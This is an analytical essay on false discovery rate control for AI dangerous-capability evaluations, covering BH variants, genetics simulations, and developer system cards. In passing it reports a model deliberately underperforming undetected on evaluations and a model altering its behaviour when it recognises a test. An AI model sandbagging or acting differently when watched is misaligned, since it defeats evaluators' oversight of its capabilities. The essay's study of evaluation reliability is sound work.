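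Running BH and publishing the strongest flag in each domain satisfies the assumption. As long as an evaluation remains flagged, its exact p-value doesn't affect which others BH flags, so the number of domains with a flag stays the same. A committee may not satisfy the assumption. If it tends to publish an extreme score alone and a moderate one alongside others, intervals that miss will tend to appear in short lists, where each miss is a larger share of the published intervals. If the selection rule is unknown, it is safe to treat k as 1. Each interval then has a confidence level of 99.5%, and all 20 cover their true values with probability at least 90% under any dependence. In the example, the interval widens to between 37.2% and 59.7%, which still excludes the threshold.

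These intervals do not control the FDR of the flags a reader might derive from them. Goeman and Solari point out that the corresponding error rate divides the number of false findings by the number of *selected* results, not by the number of findings. If a developer publishes four intervals and the only one above its threshold is a false finding, the error counts as 1/4, even though the false share of the flags is 1.

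### The options on the battery

Each guarantee assumes that the developer committed to one method, and to the full battery of 20 evaluations, before the run. A developer that applied both Holm's procedure and closed BY at 10% and then reported the more convenient list could have an FDR of up to 20%. The table uses q = 0.10 for error rates and α = 0.10 for confidence statements, and includes Focused BH for comparison.

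| Method | What the developer may choose | When | Dependence allowed | Guarantee | Flags that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BH or closed BH | nothing beyond the full list | – | independence or PRDS | FDR at most 10% | 10 |
| Focused BH, one flag per domain | the publication rule | before the results | independence or PRDS | FDR at most 10% | 3 |
| Holm | any subset of its flags | after | any | FWER at most 10% | up to 4 |
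| Closed BY | any of 25 lists | after | any | FDR at most 10% | up to 6 |
| Closed BY with a level chosen later | the list and the reported level | after | any | false share divided by reported level averages at most 1 | 6 at 8.3%, 8 at 16.3% |
| Su | any self-consistent list at level 2.05% | after | positive dependence among true nulls | FDR at most 10% | up to 4 |
| Closed testing with Simes tests | any list | after | Simes test valid for the true nulls | 90% confidence in a minimum number of true flags | all 10, at least 5 true |
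| Katsevich and Ramdas | any cutoff, or any list with a weaker bound | after | independent true nulls | 90% confidence in a minimum number of true flags | all 10, at least 7 true |
| 98% intervals for four scores | which scores to publish, by a rule that meets the assumption | after | independence | at most 10% of published intervals miss, on average | no flags, 4 scores |
| 99.5% intervals | any scores | after | any | 90% confidence that every interval covers | no flags, any number of scores |

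## How large the error is in simulations and real data

Counterexamples show only that selection can push the false discovery rate far above its target. Simulations can measure how often ordinary publication rules do so. The experimenter decides which null hypotheses are true, generates the data many times and counts the false flags that remain after filtering. Most of these simulations come from genetics, where researchers routinely shorten long lists of flags before reporting them.

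### One flag per group

A genome-wide association study tests very many genetic markers for a link with a trait. Neighbouring markers tend to vary together, so one real effect can produce a cluster of flags, and researchers usually report only the strongest marker in each cluster. This is like an AI developer publishing only the strongest flag in each domain. Katsevich and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Controlling the Rate of GWAS False Discoveries* (Brzyski, Peterson and colleagues, 2017), as finding that this practice inflates the FDR.

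Their own simulation has 500 people and 3,000 markers, arranged in 100 independent blocks of 30. Ten blocks contain a marker that affects the trait. With a target of 10% and 500 repetitions per setting, BH followed by the filter overshot the target by a wide margin, while Focused BH stayed within it. They give the details of one run:

| Method | False share before filtering | False share after filtering | Real blocks found |
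|---|---|---|---|
| BH, then the filter | 8% | 36% | 90% |
| Focused BH | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Focused BH with resampling | 0% | 0% | 80% |

A false share of 36% is consistent with nine real blocks and five false ones. Before filtering, each real block could contribute up to 30 true flags, and true flags far outnumbered false ones. The filter reduced each block to one entry, which removed most of the true flags. The 36% comes from a single run, so it is not an estimate of the FDR.

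The same thing happens on a smaller scale in a battery of 20 evaluations. Consider another constructed battery, with five evaluations in each of four domains. The model far exceeds all five cyber thresholds and none of the other 15, whose p-values are independent and uniform. BH at q = 0.10 then has an FDR of 7.5%. By the formula used earlier for the ten obvious flags, the chance of at least one false flag is

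$$1-0.975^{14}\times 0.90\approx 0.37$$

If the developer publishes only the strongest flag in each domain, the five cyber flags become one entry, so at least half of the published entries are false whenever BH makes a false flag. Averaged over all repetitions, the FDR of the published set is about 20%.

This filter can multiply the false share by at most the number of flags that one entry can replace, which is five with five evaluations per domain and 30 with 30 markers per block.

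### Hierarchies of diseases and genes

Katsevich and colleagues also ran two larger simulations on real hierarchies, again with a target of 10%. One uses 19,154 disease codes and gives real effects to 50 of the most specific ones. These 50 either all fall under one general code, form ten groups of five, or are scattered at random. The p-value for each general code combines those of the specific codes below it, and the filter keeps a flagged code only if no code below it is also flagged. They ran each setting 250 times.

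The other simulation uses 12,409 terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that links genes to biological processes. Ten genes have real effects. The filter is REVIGO, a program that groups terms with similar meanings and keeps one from each group.

BH followed by the filter exceeded the target false discovery rate in both hierarchies, while Focused BH met it. The proof for Focused BH may not cover either case, however, because it is unclear whether the p-values for the disease codes are PRDS and whether REVIGO is monotonic.

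On the disease codes, Focused BH found almost as many real effects as BH, so its stricter cutoff removed mainly false flags. It fell further short of BH on the Gene Ontology, where the resampling version recovered part of the loss. REVIGO removes a larger share of flags than the disease filter does, so Focused BH's assumption that every false flag survives filtering is less accurate there.

A simpler solution is to test only one level of the hierarchy, such as the most specific codes. The filter then has nothing to remove, so BH's guarantee holds. But in the disease simulation, this method could miss most of the real effects if the researcher chose the wrong level. A developer that ran only narrow evaluations, or only broad ones, would take the same risk.

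### Publishing only high scores

Researchers also drop flags with small estimated effects, because large effects usually matter more in practice. In genetics they often use a volcano plot, which shows each gene's statistical significance against its estimated effect, and select the genes that rank high on both. *Inflated false discovery rate due to volcano plots* (Ebrahimpoor and Goeman, 2021) measured how this selection affects BH.

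Their simulations compare 20,000 genes between two groups, with 6, 12 or 24 subjects in total. Between 1% and 80% of the genes have a real effect. After running BH at 5%, they kept the k flagged genes with the largest estimated effects, for each k from 1 to 100, and repeated every setting 1,000 times.

In the worst setting, the flag with the largest estimated effect was false 77% of the time. As k grew, the error fell towards BH's usual level.

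An estimated effect can be large because the true effect is large or because the measurements are noisy, so selecting large estimates also selects noisy genes. The error was greatest when genes with no effect were noisier than the others. It was still present when noise was unrelated to the true effects, and it mostly disappeared when the genes with real effects were noisier.

Larger samples and a larger share of real effects both increased the error. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman explain that BH then flags more genes, so there are more flags to select from. Stronger real effects reduced the error. Correlation between genes also reduced it in some settings but did not remove it.

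A developer would apply a similar filter if it published only flags whose scores exceeded the threshold by some minimum margin. Scores are noisier when an evaluation has fewer questions. Suppose two evaluations each have a threshold of 36.4%, and a flag requires a p-value of 0.05 or less. To be flagged, a model must answer at least 68 questions correctly (43.6%) if the evaluation has 156 questions, and at least 16 (53.3%) if it has 30.

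If the developer publishes only flags at least ten points above the threshold, every flag from the short evaluation qualifies, including any false ones. A model with a true success rate of 44% on the long evaluation is above the threshold, but its score will usually be too low for publication. The filter therefore favours short evaluations, and the error grows if the model's true success rate on them is below the threshold.

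A developer that cares about the margin can avoid this by including the margin in the null hypothesis. If the developer raises the threshold by ten points before the run and calculates the p-values from the new threshold, BH's guarantee applies to the margin and the developer doesn't need a filter.

#### Remedies

Ebrahimpoor and Goeman tested two remedies, Focused BH and closed testing with Simes tests. Closed testing bounds the share of false discoveries in any list chosen after seeing the data. They used it at 95% confidence and at 50%, which gives a median estimate of that share.

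The 95% bound was the most conservative and gave the fewest discoveries. The median estimate and Focused BH gave similar results, and both usually overestimated the share of discoveries that were false. But the median estimate could be too low when very few genes had real effects, and Focused BH's could be too low when the researcher kept the 50 largest effects under a very strict p-value cutoff.

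Their filters fall outside the proofs for Focused BH. To publish the k highest scores, a developer might pick the k highest in the whole battery and then drop those that are not flags. The length of the list then depends on the scores as well as the p-values, and nobody has proved that Focused BH controls the false discovery rate in that case. If the developer instead picks the k highest scores among the flags, the length depends only on the number of flags, and the proof applies.

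### What real data can show

In real data nobody knows which null hypotheses are true, so researchers can count how many findings each method reports, but not how many of them are false. The table compares five published analyses.

| Data | Hypotheses | Target FDR | BH flags | BH flags left after filtering | Focused BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases linked to one genetic variant | 3,265 | 5% | – | 28 | 24 |
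| Biological processes in breast cancer | 14,016 | 10% | 122 | 23 | 15 |
| Microbes, small family tree | 41 | 20% | 29 | 23 | 21 |
| Microbes, large family tree | 3,261 | 5% | 1,013 | 230 | 123 |
| Gene sets in two types of leukaemia | 338 | 5% | 253 | 248 | 248 |

In the disease analysis, Katsevich and colleagues used the health records of 502,616 people in the UK Biobank to test each disease for a link with HLA-B\*27:05, a variant associated with ankylosing spondylitis. BH followed by the filter left 28 diseases. Focused BH reported 24 of them, in 10 of the 22 disease classes, and Holm's procedure reported 13. The four diseases that Focused BH dropped include the only ear disease, and the data cannot show whether their links to the variant are real.

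Outside evidence can help in judging findings. Focused BH made 24 findings, including four that all three alternative methods in the comparison missed, so Katsevich and colleagues checked those four against the medical literature. They judged three plausible and the fourth, a link with benign soft-tissue tumours, more tenuous. They regard this check as far short of proper validation.

The other rows show that the share of flags lost by using Focused BH depends on the filter. In the leukaemia data, Bogomolov and Nandi kept a gene set only if every broader set above it was also flagged. This removed five of BH's 253 flags, and Focused BH reported all 248 that remained. In the large microbe tree, the same kind of filter removed more than three quarters of BH's flags, and Focused BH reported only about half of those that remained.

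No method was best on every dataset. Weighted Focused BH, which makes it easier to flag hypotheses in groups that seem to have many real effects, raised the count in the large tree from 123 to 133. An older method by Yekutieli, which starts at the top of the tree and tests below a node only if that node was flagged, found 243. In the UK Biobank data, however, Yekutieli's method found only one disease, apparently because the real links are scattered across the hierarchy.

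In the leukaemia data, Focused BH produced 248 findings. Adding Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction, which requires no assumption about dependence, reduced them to 212. None of these counts shows how many errors a stricter method prevented, since a shorter list may have fewer false flags or may miss more real effects.

#### Checking flags against held-out data

Ebrahimpoor and Goeman partly solved this problem by splitting a real dataset of gene activity in the blood of 37 children with a Shigella infection and 12 healthy children. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they analysed six children from each group and used the other children to decide which genes had real effects. They shuffled the measurements of the remaining genes between children so that the null hypotheses for those genes were true.

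The gene with the largest estimated effect was a false discovery in 16% of repetitions on average, although BH's expected error was 4.6%. In one repetition, BH flagged 546 genes and the filter kept 420 of them, 17% of which were false discoveries.

The filter cannot be the main cause of that 17%, which amounts to about 71 false flags. All of them were in the full set of 546 flags, so at least 13% of that set was false before filtering. The 16% figure is better evidence because it averages over all the repetitions.

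A developer could run a similar check by holding back part of its question bank. The held-out part would have to be large, because a short second test would miss many real capabilities and make true flags look false.

### Dependence and small batteries

Goeman tested how BH performs when PRDS, the positive dependence assumed in its proof, fails. The simulations use 200 normally distributed test statistics, with the same correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 between every pair. Between 10% and 90% of the null hypotheses are true, the target false discovery rate is 5%, and each setting is run 100,000 times. One-sided tests satisfy PRDS in this design, but two-sided tests do not.

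BH's proof also works under a weaker condition, that an expected value is at most one. This condition failed in some of the two-sided settings, but the value never rose above 1.1, which would limit the FDR to about 5.5%. The measured FDR stayed below 5% in every setting.

This suggests that BH tolerates mild violations of PRDS, but a battery of evaluations could violate it in other ways. Tests of whether a model exceeds a threshold are one-sided, so the positive correlations in this design would not violate PRDS. Negative dependence is the greater concern, and these simulations do not include it. They also apply no filter, so they provide no evidence about published subsets.

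Bogomolov and Nandi tested filters under positive dependence, in hierarchies of about 550 hypotheses. Focused BH is proven to control the FDR in this case, but the weighted version is not. Both kept the FDR within the 5% target at a moderate correlation, and the weighted version also did so at every other strength they tried short of perfect correlation. In these tests they set λ, the cutoff for estimating the share of true nulls, to 0.05, the same as the target. They used λ = 0.5 only when the original p-values were independent.

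Such estimates are less reliable when there are few tests. Brinster, Köttgen and colleagues (2018), in *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate and their application*, simulated between 4 and 1,000 tests without a filter. With 32 or fewer tests and all null hypotheses true, two methods that estimate the share of true nulls made the most false rejections. In real data on 57 genetic variants, one of these methods flagged all 57, including a variant whose effect had the opposite sign in the original data.

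Brinster and colleagues therefore recommend controlling the familywise error rate when there are few tests. Their results do not refute the adaptive version of Focused BH, which uses a more cautious estimate and is proven valid for independent p-values. But an estimate from only 20 p-values is weak support for a published flag, such as the chemistry flag that the adaptive version added in the running example.

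### From thousands of hypotheses to twenty

The proofs for Focused BH hold for any number of tests, so its guarantee applies to a battery of 20. The two causes of the inflation should also be present in a battery that small, since neither requires thousands of hypotheses. Publishing one flag per domain removes true flags from domains where the model is strong, and selecting high scores favours short, noisy evaluations.

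The sizes of these errors will not carry over to AI evaluations. In the disease simulation, only 50 of the most specific codes had real effects, whereas a capable model might exceed half of a battery's thresholds. Genetic filters often reduce hundreds of flags to a few dozen, while a developer may reduce ten to four. The 77% error for the top gene came from selecting among 20,000 genes, and the figure for 20 evaluations could be much lower. The power comparisons are also of limited use, because finding 24 diseases instead of 28 is a small loss, but a developer that loses one of four flags may lose its only warning about chemistry.

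A new simulation should therefore use about 20 evaluations, with realistic numbers of questions and scores counted in whole questions. It should vary how many thresholds the model exceeds and include both shared grading errors and negative dependence. It could then apply rules a developer might use to choose which flags to publish, such as one flag per domain, a minimum score, or leaving out capabilities that earlier models already had.

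A committee's choice of which flags to publish is harder to simulate because it does not follow a formula, but the simulation can calculate the worst-case FDR, which equals BH's FWER. In the constructed battery where the model exceeds only the five cyber thresholds, the FDR is 7.5% for the full list, about 20% for one flag per domain and 37% for the worst possible choice. A committee's error could therefore be anywhere from zero to 37%, and narrowing that range would require data on which flags real committees publish and withhold.

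## What AI developers report about dangerous-capability evaluations

Anyone who wants to simulate realistic batteries, or learn which results developers withhold, would start with the reports that developers publish alongside their models. No developer is known to use BH, or any other correction for multiple testing, to decide which dangerous-capability results count as flags. Developers could offer BH's guarantee, but readers of system cards don't currently have it, even for the complete set of results.

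### What the reports contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It names five automated evaluations in biology. Three concern known weapons: a pair of long virology tasks, the virology knowledge test that OpenAI also uses, and a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past screening at gene-synthesis companies. The other two concern novel weapons: designing RNA sequences and predicting whether modified virus shells will assemble. Experts and non-experts also probed the model by hand, and five teams of biologists took part in a planning exercise with it.

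The four cybersecurity evaluations all involve finding or exploiting software flaws. For autonomy, Anthropic relies on an index of general capability, its staff's experience working with the model, and CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose real engineering problems from the company's past. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran three further tests.

| | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
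|---|---|---|
| Evaluations named | five automated ones in biology, four in cyber, CoBench and an index for autonomy, plus human-run exercises | ten in biology and chemistry |
| What counts as crossing | numerical benchmarks for a "notable" biology result, then an overall judgement | indicative scores in biology, a description in words for the top cyber level |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for some results | 95% intervals for jailbreak tests, which measure safeguards |
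| p-values or corrections | none in biology, autonomy or cyber | biology scores compared directly with thresholds |
| Stated omissions | saturated tests dropped, some internal indicators redacted | two biology tests being retired, two saturated prompt-injection tests dropped |

Other developers divide the subject differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four domains, including harmful manipulation, and the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" for each type of risk. Meta sometimes spreads its results over several documents. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers only the evaluations most relevant to that version of the model, and the rest are in the main Muse Spark report.

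### From a benchmark to a decision

A score above one of Anthropic's biology benchmarks doesn't by itself mean a model has crossed a risk threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virology tasks, where the benchmark is 0.80, and 0.58 on the knowledge test, where it is 0.221. It beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants on both parts of the RNA task, and it predicted virus shells better than a simple use of an existing protein model. It scored below the benchmark only on the DNA test. The model met all the criteria for one pathogen, but even the lower level of concern requires meeting them for all ten.

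The model passed both automated benchmarks for novel weapons, but Anthropic concluded that it does not cross the novel-weapons threshold. The company regards the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, and it gave more weight to weaknesses that human testers found, such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also highlights this reliance on human-run evaluations.

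Treating a flag as a reason to look harder is reasonable in principle, but the final decision then has no error rate, whatever procedure produced the flags. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the system card for the next version, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agrees with the company's decision on novel weapons but calls such assessments "a function of vibes" and asks what higher score would have led to a different answer.

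In one case Anthropic discounted a result after seeing it. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the evaluation appeared saturated (recent models score too close to the top for it to separate them) and because the targets were simulated people. Those may be good reasons, but Anthropic knew the second before the run and could have left the evaluation out of the battery because of it. Discounting the result for that reason afterwards amounts to a committee veto, the kind of selection that Focused BH cannot cover, although readers can dispute the decision because Anthropic published the result.

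### How unusual is the lack of statistical tests?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The benchmarks came from research papers, so the 16% is not an estimate for system cards, but it suggests that developers who publish scores without either are following common practice in the field.

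The two system cards include some statistics, but rarely for the tests where they would be needed to apply BH. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for a set of jailbreak tests and describes one decline, on a test of hateful requests that include images, as not statistically significant, but neither concerns a dangerous-capability threshold. Anthropic gives intervals for the virology knowledge test, the DNA test and the capability index.

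Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on the index, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. It obtains the interval by recalculating the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, this method produces a spread half as large as the usual standard error. The index is more complicated than an average, so the discrepancy may be different, but I would not read these intervals as ordinary confidence intervals without checking.

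Researchers who study language models do correct for multiple tests. The sycophancy study used the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure, and the healthcare framework RISED uses Holm's procedure in nearly the same way a developer would for a battery of dangerous-capability evaluations. Lack of known methods is therefore not the obstacle.

### Results that developers leave out

Developers disclose many of their omissions. Anthropic did not run its automated AI research tasks on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already passed the best human scores on many of them. It dropped CyberGym, an older cyber benchmark, because scores had saturated. It plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work, but it published the result this time for completeness.

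Retiring a saturated evaluation before the run is often the right choice for controlling the FDR, because the evaluation is almost certain to be flagged, and that flag would make any false flags a smaller share of the total. The developer has to base this decision on results from earlier models, as Anthropic seems to have done with CyberGym.

Redaction is different because the results exist and influence the decision. Anthropic says many of its indicators of how fast AI is accelerating its own research are sensitive, and it removed them from the public version of its August 2026 risk report. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 also used a source that METR cannot disclose. In both cases, readers know something is missing, but not how many results there were or what conclusion they supported.

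#### Documented selection

The clearest evidence of undisclosed selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of general chat quality in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test several private variants and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

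If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only through independent random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. A developer who preferred a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation could report only the lowest, which would on average be too low by the same amount.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews the disclosures of leading companies and finds that the companies rarely evaluate a model both before and after adding safeguards. A result for only the safeguarded model can hide a capability, since a model that refuses to answer scores as badly as one that can't answer. Ordinary users get the safeguarded model, so a result for only the unprotected model doesn't show what they can obtain.

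In its cyber chapter, Anthropic reports capability scores only for Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. It gives no separate scores for Fable 5.1, the public version, explaining that the safeguards triggered throughout the tests and passed the work to an older model. Anthropic therefore discloses which results it left out and why.

#### Suspected selection

Other complaints, about emphasis or incomplete detail, are harder to settle. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, argues that Anthropic reported some declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The card does include the declines, so the dispute is about presentation. Simula's researchers also found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and that OpenAI and Google have similar practices.

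cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a complaint closer to selective publication. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 treats a situation as a test and lets this shape its choices, and found signs of it in 43% of the audited transcripts. According to cheema, the company disclosed these results incompletely and said little about how much the model's behaviour changes. These were tests of alignment, not of dangerous capabilities.

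These cases show that developers have tested more than they published, and that outsiders may need considerable effort to find out. None of them, documented or suspected, shows a developer hiding that a dangerous-capability evaluation had raised a flag.

### Could a developer apply BH to these results?

A developer that wanted to use BH on its next model would need a null hypothesis for each evaluation, valid p-values, a fixed number of evaluations and a form of dependence that BH tolerates. Current practice falls much further short of some of these requirements than of others.

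#### A stated null hypothesis

Biology evaluations come closest to providing a testable null hypothesis, such as "The model's average score on this virology task is at most 0.80." Cyber evaluations have no equivalent. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on an old version of Firefox, but Anthropic names no score on any of its four cyber evaluations that would put a model in its higher risk tier. It defines that tier in words, as the ability to carry out cyber operations completely autonomously and develop new attack methods. OpenAI likewise describes its Critical level, which Astra reached, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

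Whether a result is flagged also depends on which hypothesis is the null. One of Anthropic's conditions for its AI research threshold is that AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate, published shortly before the Mythos 5.2 card, that the actual acceleration is about 1.9 times and could be as high as 3. If the null hypothesis is that the acceleration is below 2, this estimate doesn't come close to rejecting it, so there is no flag. If the developer had to demonstrate safety, the null hypothesis would instead be that the acceleration is at least 2. The estimate wouldn't reject that either, so the developer would fail to demonstrate safety.

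Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench. A score clearly below that is therefore evidence that a model lacks this capability, but a high score would not establish that it has it.

The hypothesis must also specify the model version. Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations in the chapter on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but later explains that several scores on the known-weapons tests come from an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the results. Using the earlier version is sensible, but extending a conclusion based on its p-value to the released model requires a further assumption.

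#### A valid p-value

The first virology score, 0.81, is just above its benchmark of 0.80. How much evidence this provides depends on the number of attempts and how much their scores varied, which Anthropic does not state alongside the score. With ten attempts and a standard deviation of 0.05, the p-value would be about 0.27 for this task and below 0.001 for the other, where the score was 0.87. A rule that only compares scores with benchmarks treats both results the same.

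Some evaluations are too small for any outcome to produce a low p-value. In Anthropic's planning exercise, two teams included specialists in plant disease and three consisted of general microbiologists, all working with the model. The most alarming outcome would be that all three generalist teams outscored both specialist teams. There are ten ways to divide five ranked teams into groups of three and two, so if the groups were equally good, this would happen one time in ten, which gives a p-value of 0.10. In the constructed battery of 20 evaluations, with q = 0.10, BH could flag that p-value only if it flagged all 20.

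Larger evaluations can provide less information than their number of questions suggests. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, with three about each laboratory protocol. If a model's results on two questions about the same protocol have a correlation of 0.5, the 156 questions provide as much information as 78 independent ones. The p-value for Astra's score then rises from about 0.001 to about 0.014.

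The Firefox evaluation is a more extreme case. Its 250 trials start from 50 categories of crash, but in every trial the model can access all the crashes and choose the most promising to develop. If a few bugs account for most of the successes, the 245 exploits provide much more evidence about those bugs than about browser bugs in general.

Human baselines also add error. OpenAI's threshold of 36.4% is the 80th percentile of twelve experts' scores. With a random sample of twelve, a 91% confidence interval for the true 80th percentile runs from the seventh-lowest score to the highest. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by stating the null hypothesis in terms of the number 36.4% instead of expert ability. The p-value is then valid, but the flag is weaker evidence about how the model compares with experts.

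##### Errors by automated graders

Many of these evaluations use a language model to grade the answers, and a lenient grader creates false flags. On a test with 156 independent questions and the same 36.4% threshold, a flag at the 5% level requires at least 68 correct answers, which a model exactly at the threshold gets about 4% of the time. If the grader accepts one wrong answer in ten, the model's expected score rises to 42.8%, and it reaches 68 in about 45% of repetitions.

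A longer test would make the false flag more likely, because more questions reduce the random error but not the grader's bias. With 1,560 questions, the false flag would be almost certain. If the same grader had marked the human experts' answers, some of the bias would cancel out, because the threshold would rise too.

Anthropic reports results on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit 869 known software flaws. A judge checks whether each successful attack used the intended flaw. The judging method has passed a check against expert-audited transcripts. In Anthropic's results, however, the judge is always the model under test, so when a newer model scores higher, part of the difference could come from the change in judge.

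A model can also cause an evaluation to miss a real capability. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when pushed to do so. The p-values would still be valid, since they only limit false flags, but the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure could fail to flag a capability the model has.

#### The best of five attempts

Developers often try several prompts or sets of tools, since a poor setup can hide what a model can do. Reporting the most successful setup is reasonable, but the p-value has to account for the search across setups.

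Suppose the chemistry result in the constructed battery, with its p-value of 0.030, was the best of five attempts. Each attempt used a different prompt and fresh questions, and the developer calculated the p-value as if there had been only one. If the model sits exactly at the threshold under every prompt, a single attempt produces a p-value this low 3% of the time. The chance that at least one of five independent attempts does so is

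$$1-(1-0.030)^5\approx 0.141$$

and this is the correct p-value for the best attempt.

Correcting the chemistry p-value from 0.030 to 0.141 also removes the flags from two other evaluations. The biology result at 0.041 moves from ninth place to eighth, where the BH limit is 0.040, and the autonomy result at 0.048 moves to ninth, where the limit is 0.045. Both now exceed their limits, so BH flags seven evaluations instead of ten. If all 20 p-values had come from the best of five attempts, correcting them would leave only four flags.

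If the developer ignores the problem, the FDR can far exceed its 10% target. With 20 true null hypotheses and five independent attempts at each, BH is in effect applied to the best results from 100 tests. One p-value of 0.005 or lower is enough for a flag, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. The FDR is therefore at least 39%.

Attempts on the same questions will be correlated, which reduces the distortion by an unknown amount. Multiplying the smallest p-value by five is valid however the attempts depend on each other. Alternatively, a developer can choose the best prompt on practice questions and then run the real test once, on new ones. This leaves fewer questions for the real test but needs no correction.

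Another version of "best of five" counts a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves each question 10% of the time would then score 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, if its attempts are independent, and pass a threshold of 36.4%. This may be the right measure for an attacker who can keep trying and recognise success, but for a fair comparison, the experts who set the threshold would need five attempts too.

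Current reports include both good and doubtful examples of how to report repeated attempts. OpenAI shows the results of one set of jailbreak tests as a function of the number of attempts the attacker gets, which is the information a reader needs. In the RNA task, Anthropic compares the average of eight attempts with its benchmarks, which avoids the problem of singling out the best attempt. It also reports that one of the eight attempts scored higher on prediction than the best human participant. If the model's attempts and the 57 human results all came from the same distribution, the model would have the top score 12% of the time (8/65), compared with under 2% (1/58) for a single attempt chosen in advance.

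#### A fixed and known number of evaluations

BH's limits depend on m, the number of tests, which is hard to determine. Anthropic's five automated biology evaluations contain ten comparisons with a benchmark: two virology tasks, one knowledge test, two levels of concern for DNA, two human benchmarks for each of two RNA scores, and one test on virus shells. At q = 0.10, the limit for the smallest p-value would be 0.02 with m = 5 and 0.01 with m = 10. Either count is defensible if the developer commits to it beforehand.

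Testing several versions of a model during training also raises the number of tests, unless the developer decides in advance which version counts. Unpublished evaluations raise it further. Anthropic gave scores on 212 benchmarks to METR. Many of these benchmarks probably measure general ability and would not belong among dangerous-capability evaluations, but an outsider cannot tell which ones.

In the constructed battery, if the developer had really run 40 evaluations and the 20 it didn't mention all had large p-values, the limits would be half as high. BH would then flag six evaluations instead of ten.

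The evaluations also change between models. Anthropic recently updated the virology knowledge test. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, but on the new one Opus 5 scores 0.55 and Mythos 5 scores 0.59. For the RNA task, the company now also reports two measures that it found better at separating recent models. If a developer chose its measures this way and then tested them on the same results, its p-values would be invalid. Anthropic avoided this by continuing to apply its benchmarks to the original measures.

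Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a follow-up analysis that found "evidence of behavioral impact" in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities. Because the report gives the total, readers can tell that the other 17 evaluations showed no such evidence, which they could not learn from a list of flags alone.

#### Tolerable dependence

Dependence between evaluations is probably the least serious obstacle. Sharing material makes their random errors dependent, but testing the same model doesn't by itself do so. ExploitGym takes some of its targets from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which also supplies the targets for Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz evaluation. Another 181 come from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that ExploitBench tests. If ExploitGym has bugs in common with either evaluation, a selection that happened to include bugs the model can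 exploit would raise both scores.

PRDS is therefore plausible, though not certain. Each attempt in the RNA and virus-shell tests has its own allowance of time and computation, so negative dependence from a shared budget is unlikely. A developer that still has doubts could use Holm's procedure or closed BY.

A mistake in the shared software or grader is a different problem if it recurs in every run. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations because of a configuration error. A similar error that inflated scores across a dangerous-capability battery would make many of the p-values too small at once. Methods that allow for any dependence among p-values would not help, because they still require each p-value to be valid by itself.

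## Flags that are withheld

BH and the procedures built on it limit the false flags that a developer publishes, but not the true flags that it withholds. Suppose all ten flags in the running example are true and the developer publishes only the strongest cyber flag. The FDP of the published set is zero, even though the developer has withheld nine true flags, six of them in biology, autonomy and chemistry. Publishing nothing also gives an FDP of zero, by definition.

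### Measuring what is missing

Genovese and Wasserman (2002), in *Operating characteristics and extensions of the false discovery rate procedure*, introduced a counterpart to the FDR for missed effects. Their talk *A Large-Sample Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (2002) defines the false non-discovery proportion as the share of unflagged tests whose null hypothesis is false:

$$\mathrm{FNP}=\frac{\#\{\text{unflagged evaluations whose null is false}\}}{m-|R|}$$

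It counts as zero if the procedure flags everything. The false non-discovery rate (FNR) is its expected value.

Suppose the model exceeds 12 thresholds in the running example, and BH flags ten of them and misses two. The FNP is then 2/10, or 20%. It stays at 20% however many of those flags the developer publishes, because a withheld flag still belongs to the flagged set R. Genovese and Wasserman use the FNR to choose the test cutoff that misses least while keeping the FDR within its target. The FNR therefore measures the test's sensitivity rather than the developer's openness.

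Treating every unpublished evaluation as unflagged would make the measure change when the developer withholds flags. If the developer published one flag, 11 of the other 19 evaluations (58%) would have false nulls. But this figure counts both evaluations that were too short to detect a capability and flags that the developer withheld.

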